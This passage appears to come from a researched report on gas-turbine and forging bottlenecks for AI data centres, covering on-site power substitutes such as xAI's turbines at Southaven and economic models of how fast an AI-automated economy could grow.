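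Manufacturers have money to expand. Siemens Energy made a record profit of €4.1 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden Euro*, and announced a further share buyback of up to €9 billion, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). Its $1 billion investment programme for American factories also covers grid and compression equipment. GE Vernova doubled its buyback and agreed to buy a maker of grid components for $9 billion, according to Phillips's *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (2026). In January 2025, GE Vernova had announced an investment of just over $160 million at Greenville.

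However, a company that holds back output also gives up future service revenue. Siemens Energy expects to earn about €400 million from servicing each gigawatt over its lifetime. If it turned away 10 GW of orders to keep prices high, it would lose about €4 billion in service revenue, and a rival could take the customers for decades. Manufacturers are therefore unlikely to be deliberately keeping output far below what they could sell. Scarcity probably just makes them comfortable waiting for better evidence that demand will last.

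Suppliers are probably the main limit on turbine output until about 2028, because the castings and forgings for the next increase are already on order and more money now would not bring them much sooner. A foundry that began expanding in 2026 could be delivering blades by 2030 if it learned as quickly as established ones. It would also need someone to guarantee the orders, so whether it expands depends on how confident turbine makers are.

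Foundries and turbine makers could grow faster if customers carried more of the risk of a slump. In an AI-driven boom, technology companies could remove that risk by paying for a whole foundry in advance, but the owners would still have to equip it, train its workers and qualify its blades. Rushing this work has its own dangers. Shingledecker and Noble warn that quality problems can appear when supply chains are stretched, and that operators often discover them only once the parts are in use.

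### More output from the same plants

Mitsubishi is trying to repeat what GE did at Greenville around 2000. Designers and workers at its Takasago factory have made more than 1,000 suggestions for improvement. The plant used to build turbines in the order customers bought them, so crews kept switching between models. It now plans to build five to ten of the same model in a row, to spend less time and money on changeovers.

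The company expects such changes to contribute to a 30 per cent increase in output by fiscal 2028. It is considering a further increase of 50 per cent or more, which would bring output to about twice the 2024 level (1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95). It is also upgrading its precision-casting plants to make more of the scarce parts itself.

The first step shows that some of today's wait comes from how manufacturers organise their work. Mitsubishi could have changed its production sequence at little cost before the boom, but with few orders it had little reason to, and it would have had fewer identical turbines to build in a row.

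### New suppliers

High prices have attracted competitors, but so far these companies are adding little capacity. Manufacturers outside the big three have about a third of world capacity but will supply only about 20 per cent of the increase by 2030, according to BloombergNEF. Their additions come to about 7 GW, a tenth of current world capacity. The big three's share is therefore likely to rise from 66 to about 70 per cent.

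Doosan Enerbility, the South Korean company that took many of the reactor orders Muroran had hoped for, has had the most success. It brought out a large modern turbine just as demand rose sharply and won an order for 1.9 GW, according to SemiAnalysis. ServerNews reports that it has overtaken Siemens Energy in number of U.S. turbine orders. BloombergNEF expects it to more than double its capacity. Doosan's own forge should make it less dependent on other companies for rotor parts.

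Ansaldo Energia of Italy has returned to the American market and is expanding its assembly lines by 28 per cent. Bruch expects more companies to enter the market for mid-sized turbines, but sees this as a response to unusually high demand rather than a lasting change.

Chinese makers have further to go with large turbines. Dongfang Electric put a 50 MW heavy turbine of its own design into commercial service in 2023, but most of the capacity buyers order is in much larger machines. Chinese makers do have a large home market to learn in. S&P Global expects China's gas-fired capacity to grow from about 164 GW in 2025 to 270 GW by 2035, entirely through large plants that combine gas and steam turbines.

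A new turbine maker shortens the queue only if it brings new sources of blades and rotors. If Doosan or Ansaldo buys blades from the same Western foundries as GE Vernova, it will mostly shift the shortage to other turbine makers. Chinese companies could add more to world supply if they developed their own foundries, as they did with nuclear forges. American utilities might still refuse to buy Chinese turbines, as many do with Chinese transformers, but they would benefit if buyers elsewhere left the queue for Western ones.

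## Data centres that found other power sources

Builders of AI data centres care more about speed than cost, and the shortage of heavy turbines has not stopped the most determined of them. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, estimates that an AI data centre earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt (MW), according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. At that rate, a one-gigawatt (GW) site that opens a year late loses $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue. The most determined builders rented or bought smaller machines and paid more for dirtier power. But there are too few of these substitutes to power more than a small share of new data centres, and many sites are still waiting.

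### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. xAI says the first phase took 122 days. The local grid could supply only a small part of the power the site needed, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers, and the first chips were running by July.

xAI's site had more than 400 MW of turbines at first, according to the International Energy Agency's report on AI and energy (IEA, 2026). *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026) summarises a CNBC film that puts the number of turbines at 35. On those figures, the turbines averaged about 12 MW each, compared with about 400 MW for a large heavy turbine. xAI started them without air permits, arguing that they were temporary. In July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15.

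By then xAI had begun to replace the turbines. A 150 MW grid connection opened in May 2025, with 150 MW of batteries as backup. The turbines had saved about ten months on that first 150 MW.

The IEA describes the turbines as a bridge to the grid connection. Owen says instead that xAI had meant to stay off the grid but that the data centre's changing load kept damaging the turbines. Both accounts could be partly true. Changing load is a real technical problem because thousands of chips training a model start and stop together. In one case the IEA cites, a block of a data centre went from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A 50 MW turbine derived from an aircraft engine needs about a minute to add that much. Batteries can supply the difference, so a site with its own turbines needs them too.

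xAI then did the same thing on a larger scale. To power its second data centre, Colossus 2, it put turbines on the site of an old power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, which it had acquired in mid-2025. By July 2026 the plant had 69 temporary turbines and a capacity of about 1,775 MW, Gaffney reports. Four or five of the largest heavy turbines would produce as much, but a new buyer would wait about five years for them and then need another 18 months or so to install them. xAI took about one year.

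xAI could run its gas turbines because Mississippi had ruled that portable turbines could operate for up to a year without air permits. Federal rules were stricter, and *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) reported in February that the turbines were violating them. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. According to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026), emails from the regulator then showed that xAI had installed 59 turbines without permits, twice the number it had admitted.

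At the end of July, the company, by then part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It has also been installing machines with permits, including eight converted jet engines, according to *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* (Tom's Hardware).

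xAI could move this fast partly because many of the turbines already existed. Leasing companies keep mobile turbines for oilfields, emergencies and power stations under repair. But a rental fleet is a stock, and once a few large customers have taken it, the next one has to wait for a factory.

### Engines, fuel cells and old jet engines

Other developers have tried most of the alternatives.

| Substitute | Unit size | Efficiency | Data centre order or site |
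|---|---|---|---|
| New turbine derived from an aircraft engine | 30 to 50 MW | about 40% | Crusoe: 29 turbines, 1.21 GW |
| Refurbished jet engine | 48 MW | about 40% | two projects: 21 turbines, 1 GW |
| Piston engine | 2 to 20 MW | 40 to 50% | Oracle: 2.3 GW |
| Fuel cell | about 0.3 MW | 50 to 60% | Oracle: first site promised within 90 days |
| Solar with batteries | any size | burns no fuel | Crusoe, Nevada: 12 MW |

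Crusoe is the developer of a large campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. The campus has a grid connection, but Crusoe also got a permit for about 360 MW of gas turbines there. In December 2025 it ordered 29 more turbines for other sites from Boom Supersonic, a start-up that was developing an airliner and had never sold a power turbine. Boom valued its orders at $1.25 billion, or about $1,030 per kilowatt for the machines alone. It planned to deliver the first in 2027 and to make 4 GW of turbines a year by 2030.

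ProEnergy, a company in Missouri, rebuilds engines from retired airliners as generators. By late 2025 it had sold 21 of them for two data centre projects.

Piston engines, which work like those in ships, need no single-crystal blades. In October 2025 the software company Oracle agreed to take 2.3 GW of them from the supplier VoltaGrid. Oracle had already turned to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Their maker, Bloom Energy, promised in July 2025 to power an Oracle data centre within 90 days, and planned to double its factory's output to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026.

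Solar panels and batteries have powered only small sites so far. A data centre in Nevada runs on panels and used car batteries that store 63 megawatt-hours. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a one-gigawatt site would need at least four gigawatts of panels, plus enough batteries for the night and another power source for cloudy weeks.

Solar is the only substitute that factories already make in huge volumes. The world installed around 600 GW of panels in 2024. If their output averages a sixth of their maximum, they add as much electricity as 100 GW of plant running nonstop, which is more than a year's production of gas turbines could supply. The IEA finds that a mix of wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80 per cent of a data centre's use hour by hour at a broadly competitive cost. Buyers who need power day and night at a particular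 site still mostly choose gas. Batteries also carry a supply risk, since China has about 99 per cent of the manufacturing capacity for the type used in nearly all large storage systems.

### Why a site off the grid needs spare machines

Data centre operators typically aim to have power at least 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A single gas turbine is available only 85 to 95 per cent of the time, so a developer has to buy spares. The IEA estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre without a grid connection needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more.

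A hypothetical site that needs 300 MW might use 30 MW turbines, each available 95 per cent of the time. With ten turbines, all of them would be available only 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). With sixteen, at least ten would be available for all but about three minutes a year.

With heavy turbines of 300 MW, the site would need only one running at a time. But to match the reliability of the sixteen small ones, it would have to own four, because the chance that all four are down at once is 0.05⁴, or again about three minutes a year. It would then have 1,200 MW of turbines instead of 480 MW.

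This largely cancels the price advantage of large machines. The IEA assumes a cost of $2,500 per kilowatt for a plant with 50 MW turbines and $1,450 for one with 300 MW turbines. If 30 MW turbines cost the same per kilowatt as 50 MW ones, the plant with sixteen 30 MW turbines would cost $1.2 billion and the one with four 300 MW turbines $1.74 billion. For a site of this size with no grid connection, small turbines would be the sensible choice even without a queue for heavy ones. Heavy turbines are cheaper at larger sites or on a grid, where many power stations back each other up.

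The calculation assumes that turbines fail independently. Turbines that share one gas pipeline all stop if the pipeline fails, so some sites also need stored fuel or diesel generators.

### How much the substitutes add

The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generators by 2030. Even if they had none at the start of 2026, they would add an average of only 3 to 5 GW a year. According to the IEA, the leading gas turbine makers can produce 50 to 60 GW a year, so on-site generators add the equivalent of about a tenth of that at most. Some of these generators are turbines from the same makers.

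After subtracting the spares, the IEA estimates that these generators could serve 9 to 20 GW of data centre demand. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) puts the expected growth in global data centre capacity at about 120 GW by the end of the decade. On-site gas would therefore cover roughly 8 to 17 per cent of that growth.

The substitutes cannot grow much faster because they depend on some of the same suppliers. Turbines derived from aircraft engines need blades from the foundries that serve airlines and heavy turbine makers. Refurbished engines reuse old cores, but the supply of retired airliners is limited, and airlines that cannot get new planes keep flying their old ones. Piston engines and fuel cells don't need blades from these foundries, but like the other substitutes, they usually need transformers and switchgear to connect them to the data centre. These are often smaller and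 easier to buy than the largest grid transformers.

Waits for the substitutes appear to have lengthened as more buyers turned to them. In 2024 xAI could rent turbines and have them running within months. By the end of 2025 Crusoe was ordering turbines, for delivery from 2027, from a company that had not yet produced any. It probably would not have taken that risk if established makers could have supplied enough machines sooner.

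Fuel cells may be an exception, because their makers build many identical small units and could probably add production lines more easily than a blade foundry can. But even two gigawatts of fuel cells a year is only 3 to 4 per cent of what the leading turbine makers produce.

### Sites that are still waiting

Most developers who planned to generate their own power have not got far. The IEA tracked 63 on-site power plants by satellite, with a planned capacity of 50 GW. Construction had not started on nearly 90 per cent of that capacity in February 2025, or on 75 per cent a year later. The share that was complete or nearly complete stayed at about 5 per cent. The planned sizes can also be misleading. *Meeting the Moment* (Ross, 2026) describes a planned $33 billion, 9.2 GW gas plant in Ohio whose developer has so far set out plans for only 0.8 GW.

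The IEA concludes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that on-site generation may not be a faster route for data centres at scale, given the shortage of turbines. What happened at Southaven is consistent with this, because a single company can still obtain turbines when there are too few for many companies to do the same.

Sites that rely on the grid are also late. Ross cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that between a third and a half of the American data centres planned for 2026 would probably be delayed or cancelled. Developers had planned 12 to 16 GW, but only 5 GW was under construction. Ross calls the turbine shortage a leading cause, but it was not the only one. At Abilene, OpenAI and Oracle dropped an expansion after financing talks collapsed.

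The IEA's forecasts are perhaps better evidence that equipment is holding the industry back. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and were expected to spend 75 per cent more in 2026. Yet the agency hardly changed its forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a slide deck from June, attributes this to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains, including gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, computer memory and the packaging of advanced chips.

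The agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 gives an only slightly higher forecast of roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year for data centres by 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). It also counts 93 large "AI factories" that will need around 50 GW, according to Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). O'Sullivan's article on the outlook says that some finished data centres stand without power because transformers are in short supply and a new high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long to build as a data centre, which takes two or three years.

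Even so, the shortages have not stopped AI from growing quickly. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA, a rate that would double it in 21 months. These data centres could grow that fast because they were still a small part of the economy and could outbid other buyers for equipment. The IEA expects their growth to slow, with electricity use tripling between 2025 and 2030, or doubling about every three years.

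### What the time cost

A one-gigawatt data centre that runs at 70 per cent of its capacity uses about 6.1 terawatt-hours a year. In the cheapest American states, a large industrial customer pays about $60 per megawatt-hour for grid power. The IEA estimates that on-site gas power costs $180 to $220 if the turbines are available 85 per cent of the time, and less if they are more reliable. At those prices, generating power on site costs the developer an extra $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year.

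That is less than a tenth of the $10 billion to $12 billion that Cleanview's estimate implies the site would earn. A developer that opened one year early could pay the premium for ten years and still roughly break even or come out ahead. It would also do well if it used the turbines only briefly. At $2,500 per kilowatt, 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines would cost $3.3 billion to $4.3 billion, or three to five months of revenue, and the developer could resell them afterwards.

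Revenue from early power is not all profit, and a data centre needs chips as well as power to earn it. The IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027, so some developers who pay for early power may not be able to use all of it.

In Europe the case for on-site gas is much weaker. At an efficiency of 40 per cent, a turbine burns about 8.5 million British thermal units of gas for each megawatt-hour. At the 2025 European price of $12 per million, the fuel alone costs $102 per megawatt-hour, while industrial customers pay about $150 for grid power with everything included. This helps explain why nearly all the projects are in the United States.

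The extra emissions depend on what the turbines replace. A modern power station that combines gas and steam turbines is almost 60 per cent efficient, so a small turbine at 40 per cent burns about 50 per cent more gas for the same electricity. For a one-gigawatt data centre, that adds about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The IEA's November outlook projects a 70 per cent rise in data-centre emissions by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Since the centres' electricity use would roughly double, average emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 15 per cent.

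The harm to people who live near the turbines is more immediate. According to estimates in *Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines* (Morales, 2026), about half of the unpermitted turbines at Southaven could emit 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides and 22 tons of formaldehyde a year. Neighbours told Gaffney that the constant drone kept their children awake. xAI was several years ahead of a buyer of heavy turbines partly because Mississippi let it run its turbines before anyone had approved their emissions. In a stricter state, a developer would have had to wait for the permit even with the turbines already on site.

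## Models of AI-driven industrial growth and what they assume about lead times

In the most detailed model of an economy run entirely by AI and robots, output could double in about a year. The model assumes that new buildings take about half a year to become useful and new equipment about a month. But heavy forges and transformer factories have taken around three years to expand. If all capital took that long to become useful, output in a simple version of the model would still double in a little over two years. If everything depended on a single part with no substitute, however, output could grow no faster than the supply of that part.

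### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, make the case for fast growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. Factories cannot make the people needed to run the machines they build. If AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies, robots could staff the factories that make robots, and the workforce would grow as fast as those factories could produce it.

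Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-driven industrial growth to happen in stages. At first, AI would direct human workers. They think this could raise physical output about tenfold, through better workers, better-run companies and office staff moving to manual jobs. Fully automated factories would come next, and they estimate a one-year doubling time for the first of these, using today's physical technology. Eventually there would be tiny machines that might double in number within days or weeks.

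Each year, American manufacturers produce goods worth about half the value of their buildings and machines. If all of that output went into more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

The other estimate starts from the price of a robot. If a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year by working day and night, it pays for itself in five months. But new robots need new factories, which now take one to two years to build. To keep up with a five-month doubling, builders would have to finish them in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimated doubling time to one to two years, then shorten it to about one year because AI would also make the robots cheaper to produce.

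Both estimates treat the stock of machines as a single sum of money. They allow for the extra cost of building quickly, but not for a particular machine that nobody can deliver quickly at any price.

### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, breaks the economy down into about 400 industries. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he asks what would happen if AI could do all the work that people do, but production methods otherwise stayed as they were in 2017. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

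The data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for steel in car manufacturing, for example, is the dollars of steel that go into each dollar's worth of cars. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points.

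An invented group of factories shows how to get a growth rate from such figures. The factories make $100 million of goods a year with $75 million of buildings and machines. They use up $50 million of the goods as materials and $5 million to replace worn-out equipment. The remaining $45 million can go into new capital:

growth rate = (output − materials − replacements) ÷ capital = 45 ÷ 75 = 0.6 a year

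If the new capital goes straight to work and helps to make more, the group doubles in about 14 months.

With hundreds of industries, the surplus also has to come in the right proportions, because extra concrete is no use to a factory that is short of machine tools. One mix of industries lets them all expand together at the highest steady rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this mix, and economists call the resulting rate the von Neumann growth rate. The calculation assumes that the economy reinvests all its output.

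*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, from Binder's series of posts with the full calculations, finds that the fastest-growing mix would raise machinery from 1.1 per cent of output in today's American economy to 17.1 per cent, primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent.

### A first doubling of four to five years

The table shows how Binder's main estimate falls as he adds costs and delays. It assumes that plants run day and night, as in a wartime emergency, with normal pauses for maintenance.

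| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining that needs twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Time to build and install new capital | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output going to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |

These rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.79 multiplies output by 2.2 in a year, not by 1.79.

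They also describe an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines, so its first doubling would take longer. Binder finds that electricity generation, which he treats as a guide to the whole economy, would double in about four years and again in another two. With plausible delays and rates of saving, the first doubling takes four to five years in most versions of his model. If people reinvest only 30 per cent of output and all capital takes a year to become useful, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

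Machinery and metals grow much faster in the model than electricity does, because their output starts out so small compared with what rapid growth needs. Electricity is the slowest important sector because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. Short delays are also hardest to assume for electricity, because it uses heavy turbines, large transformers and reactor vessels.

If the economy reinvests as much as it can, electricity output first doubles in 2.4 years with no delay and in 5.6 years if all capital takes a year to become useful. The one-year delay adds about three years, probably because the economy has to make machines that make other machines before it can build many more power stations. If the relationship is linear, a two-year delay would push the first doubling to almost nine years.

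### Half a year for buildings, a month for equipment

Binder's main estimate uses an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* points out that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, although most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build one in three to six months.

The lag is shorter than the construction time because builders use materials gradually. If a factory takes a year to build, the first steel sits idle for a year and the last machine for almost no time, so the average lag is about six months. Binder's six-month lag therefore implies a construction time of roughly a year.

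He mentions that specialised equipment can take over a year to arrive, but gives it no separate lag. The slowest case he tests assumes lags of two years for structures and six months for all equipment. Growth then falls to 0.46 a year before counting the extra mining costs, which still means doubling every 18 months.

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* replaces the two averages with a lag for each industry. It leaves out the long waits for turbines and transformers because these "reflect queue depth, not build time", and allows three months to make a power transformer. Three months is realistic for the factory work, though designing the transformer and buying materials can add months.

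Leaving out the queues is reasonable in this kind of model, because every industry expands in step with demand. The model still needs a realistic expansion time, however, and the one it uses looks optimistic. Forges and transformer factories have taken roughly three years to expand. If that holds generally and spending is spread evenly over the period, the average lag is about 18 months, three times what Binder assumes for structures.

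Some of those three years were spent waiting for specialised machinery, which may itself have had a queue of orders. Binder also assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory delay. This might not matter much for transformers, but for reactor forgings it would remove some of the longest delays on record, including those that protect the public.

Part 3 also lets the automated economy change its methods, for instance by doing without offices and building cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Binder's central estimate for the doubling time then falls to between four and eight months.

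### What a longer lag does to growth

A formula for an economy with only one industry, which Binder gives in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, shows what longer lags would do. Suppose that the economy turns all its output into new machines, but that each machine starts work only after a fixed lag. The machines starting work today then come from the smaller economy that existed one lag ago. If the economy grows at a steady rate g, that earlier economy was e^(−g × lag) times as large as today's. So

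g = g₀ × e^(−g × lag)

where g₀ is the growth rate with no lag. The rate g appears on both sides because faster growth makes the earlier economy smaller by comparison, which in turn limits growth.

The table shows the formula's results for a g₀ of 0.79 a year, Binder's rate before mining costs and lags. These results are illustrative and are not his estimates.

| Lag before capital is useful | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
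|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| 18 months | 0.42 | 1.6 years |
| 3 years | 0.31 | 2.2 years |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 4.3 years |

With a three-year lag, for example, the economy that made today's new machines was 39 per cent of today's size. Growth is therefore 39 per cent of 0.79, or 0.31. The six-month result matches Binder's 0.59 by coincidence, because his figure includes higher mining costs and a shorter lag for equipment.

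Long lags slow growth but do not stop it. Even if all capital took five years to become useful, output would double in less than three years, far faster than any large economy grows today. But even with no consumption, a three-year lag would push the doubling time slightly past the two-year end of AI timescales.

When lags are long, making machines more productive raises growth less. With a three-year lag, doubling g₀ to 1.58 raises growth only from 0.31 to 0.43. Cutting the lag to 18 months instead would raise growth almost as much.

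### When one part has no substitute

An average lag is a poor guide to the lag for a single scarce part. Even a table with 400 industries combines thousands of products, and a plant that makes something essential may account for only a tiny share of its industry's sales. When a reader asked about advanced computer chips, Binder doubted that they would hold back growth, but conceded that he had not studied them in detail and that a larger sector could contain a hidden bottleneck.

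Binder uses American tables and assumes an economy that does not trade, so it in effect treats every import as if an American industry made it by its usual methods. This is a further problem for heavy components, because some of them, such as the largest forgings for an AP1000, have no American maker. The tables can record what an American buyer paid for a forging from Doosan, but not what it would take to build a forge like Doosan's.

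The danger is greatest when users need a part in fixed proportion to everything else. Suppose that every unit of output requires a fixed amount of electricity, that all of it comes from heavy gas turbines, and that the turbine fleet can grow by only 11 per cent a year, which is about the rate at which turbine makers plan to expand their capacity. The economy can then grow by only 11 per cent a year and takes 6.6 years to double, however fast its other industries could expand.

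If the other industries doubled their capacity every two years anyway, they would be eight times as large after six years, but the turbine fleet would be only 1.9 times as large. More than three-quarters of their capacity would be idle for lack of power.

The 11 per cent reflects makers' caution as well as physical limits, and real economies have other sources of electricity. The example is still useful because it shows that a part might account for a thousandth of the economy's costs and still halt its growth, which the average in an input-output table can obscure.

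### The weak-link argument

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has long argued that production is only as strong as its weakest links. Economists call this the O-ring theory, after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes one of his examples. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because the work still depends on tasks that have improved much less.

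Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model growth in which a shortage of some inputs can limit output. The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace a scarce input with more of another. At zero, they need inputs in fixed proportions, and at one, they spend the same share of their money on each input whatever its price. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so even unlimited amounts of most inputs cannot fully make up for a shortage of the rest.

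They give a formula for the gain if some inputs became unlimited and the others stayed as they were:

gain in output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of today's costs spent on the inputs that become unlimited, and σ is the elasticity. If AI could do unlimited amounts of a third of all work, measured by cost, output would rise by less than 20 per cent. Software is about 2 per cent of the economy, and making it alone unlimited would raise output by less than 2 per cent.

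In their simulations, growth speeds up slowly. If AI continues past patterns of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and output explodes by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) likewise concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth cannot accelerate much until most of the weak links are automated.

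Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this question of weak links explains most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. The date of automation also matters. The blogger Bayesian Investor, replying to a talk by Jones in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, partly because they expect automation sooner than Jones does.

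Jones and Tonetti's weak links are tasks that only people can do. A task that machines can never do would limit growth permanently. Turbine blades and forgings are weak links only while their supply lags demand, because an automated economy could build more foundries and forges.

The same formula can still show how much a temporary shortage might limit output. If a part accounts for 1 per cent of today's costs and its supply never grows while everything else becomes unlimited, s is 99 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.1, output could then rise to only 1.7 times its present level. At 0.3 it could rise to 7.2 times, and at 0.5 to 100 times. If producers could find no substitute for the part, output could not rise at all.

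At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, then, the economy could almost double three times without an extra unit of the part. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that bottlenecks are a relatively weak objection to explosive growth, because output could still increase enormously before the bottlenecks stopped it. Even so, they think explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not if AI can automate almost everything.

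The right elasticity for heavy components is unclear. The figure of 0.3 describes broad groups of tasks, and applying it to a sevenfold expansion means extrapolating well beyond anything economists have observed. The right value also depends on how much time users have to adapt. A speaker at the Hoover Institution explained that losing a cheap input such as chips can at first disrupt everything made with it, but in the longer run users adjust and the damage is closer to the cost of the input itself. On AI timescales, the economy might double before users finish adjusting.

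### Substitutes, early orders and night shifts

In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, an economy that runs largely on fossil fuels grows at 0.79 a year before lags. If nuclear power supplied all the electricity and replaced fossil fuels elsewhere, growth would be 0.50, using cost projections for 2030. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, it would be 0.45. By these figures, giving up gas turbines altogether in favor of solar would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18.

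A reliable grid would need more than four hours of storage, so the real cost would be higher. Nuclear power would replace the queue for turbines with one for reactor vessels, and all these power sources need transformers. But the calculation suggests that a shortage of heavy turbines, on its own, would be unlikely to limit an automated economy's growth to 11 per cent a year for long.

Solar panels also limit growth, through the time they take to generate as much energy as went into making them. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* gives the example of a panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, so it recovers that energy in ten days. This would limit how fast an economy powered by such panels could grow, but much less than a five-year wait for a turbine would.

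Another answer to long lead times is to overbuild the slow components early, as Binder suggested in his reply about chips. Under the lag formula, if 2 per cent of the economy's capital consists of heavy components with a five-year lag and the rest has a six-month lag, growth falls only from 0.59 to 0.52 a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 1.3 years.

That apparently small effect requires remarkable foresight. At that rate, the economy grows about thirteenfold in five years, so the makers of heavy components would have to start work now on the parts for an economy that size. About a sixth of all investment would go into components that make up only 2 per cent of the capital in use.

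Buyers cannot place early orders retrospectively, so if the boom took them by surprise, the parts arriving in its first five years would be those already on order when it began. Existing makers have also been unwilling to expand even for growth far smaller than thirteenfold. Early ordering could work well once an automated economy was growing steadily and its planners trusted the forecasts, but it would help much less with the first doubling.

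Running plants day and night would help sooner. In Binder's model, it raises growth from 0.56 to 0.79 a year before lags are included, because the same buildings and machines produce more. Each factory can make this gain only once. A plant that now runs 40 hours a week could produce at most 4.2 times as much by running all 168, or about two doublings. Furnaces that heat steel for days at a time probably run through the night already, so the gain at a forge would mostly come from machining, inspection and a fuller schedule for the press.

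Binder argues that if machines could do all but one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. Heavy equipment is much less flexible than people. A car factory with spare capacity could make some parts for a new forge, but its presses could not shape a reactor vessel.

### Epoch AI's count of robot parts

Denain and Rivière (2026) look for the parts that would run out first as robot production grows in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study from the research group Epoch AI. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and ask how many the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

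The first delay is building new factories. Denain and Rivière think that a well-funded Chinese company could build a robot factory in six to nine months, but that it would usually take two years or more in the West. Converting an existing car plant could cut the Western time to between six and ten months. Their estimates are close to Binder's, at least for China.

They also compared the world's output of each component with the number a humanoid robot needs. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers, one type of precision reducer, each year, and each humanoid needs six. Even if all of them went into humanoids, they would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

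An input-output table would barely show this limit, because reducers are a small part of the machinery industry. But the limit would not last long. Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise reducer output ten- to thirtyfold by 2030, doubling it roughly every 12 to 17 months.

Denain and Rivière combine the two limits in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of AGI, but he assumes that AI and robots do the work. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and workers, and leave out any help from the robots already built.

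During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold after the government turned car factories over to war work. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but the United States still needed four years to build the industry from almost nothing. Industries can evidently double in less than a year when a government removes obstacles, though fighter planes and rubber were much easier to spread across many plants than the largest forgings.

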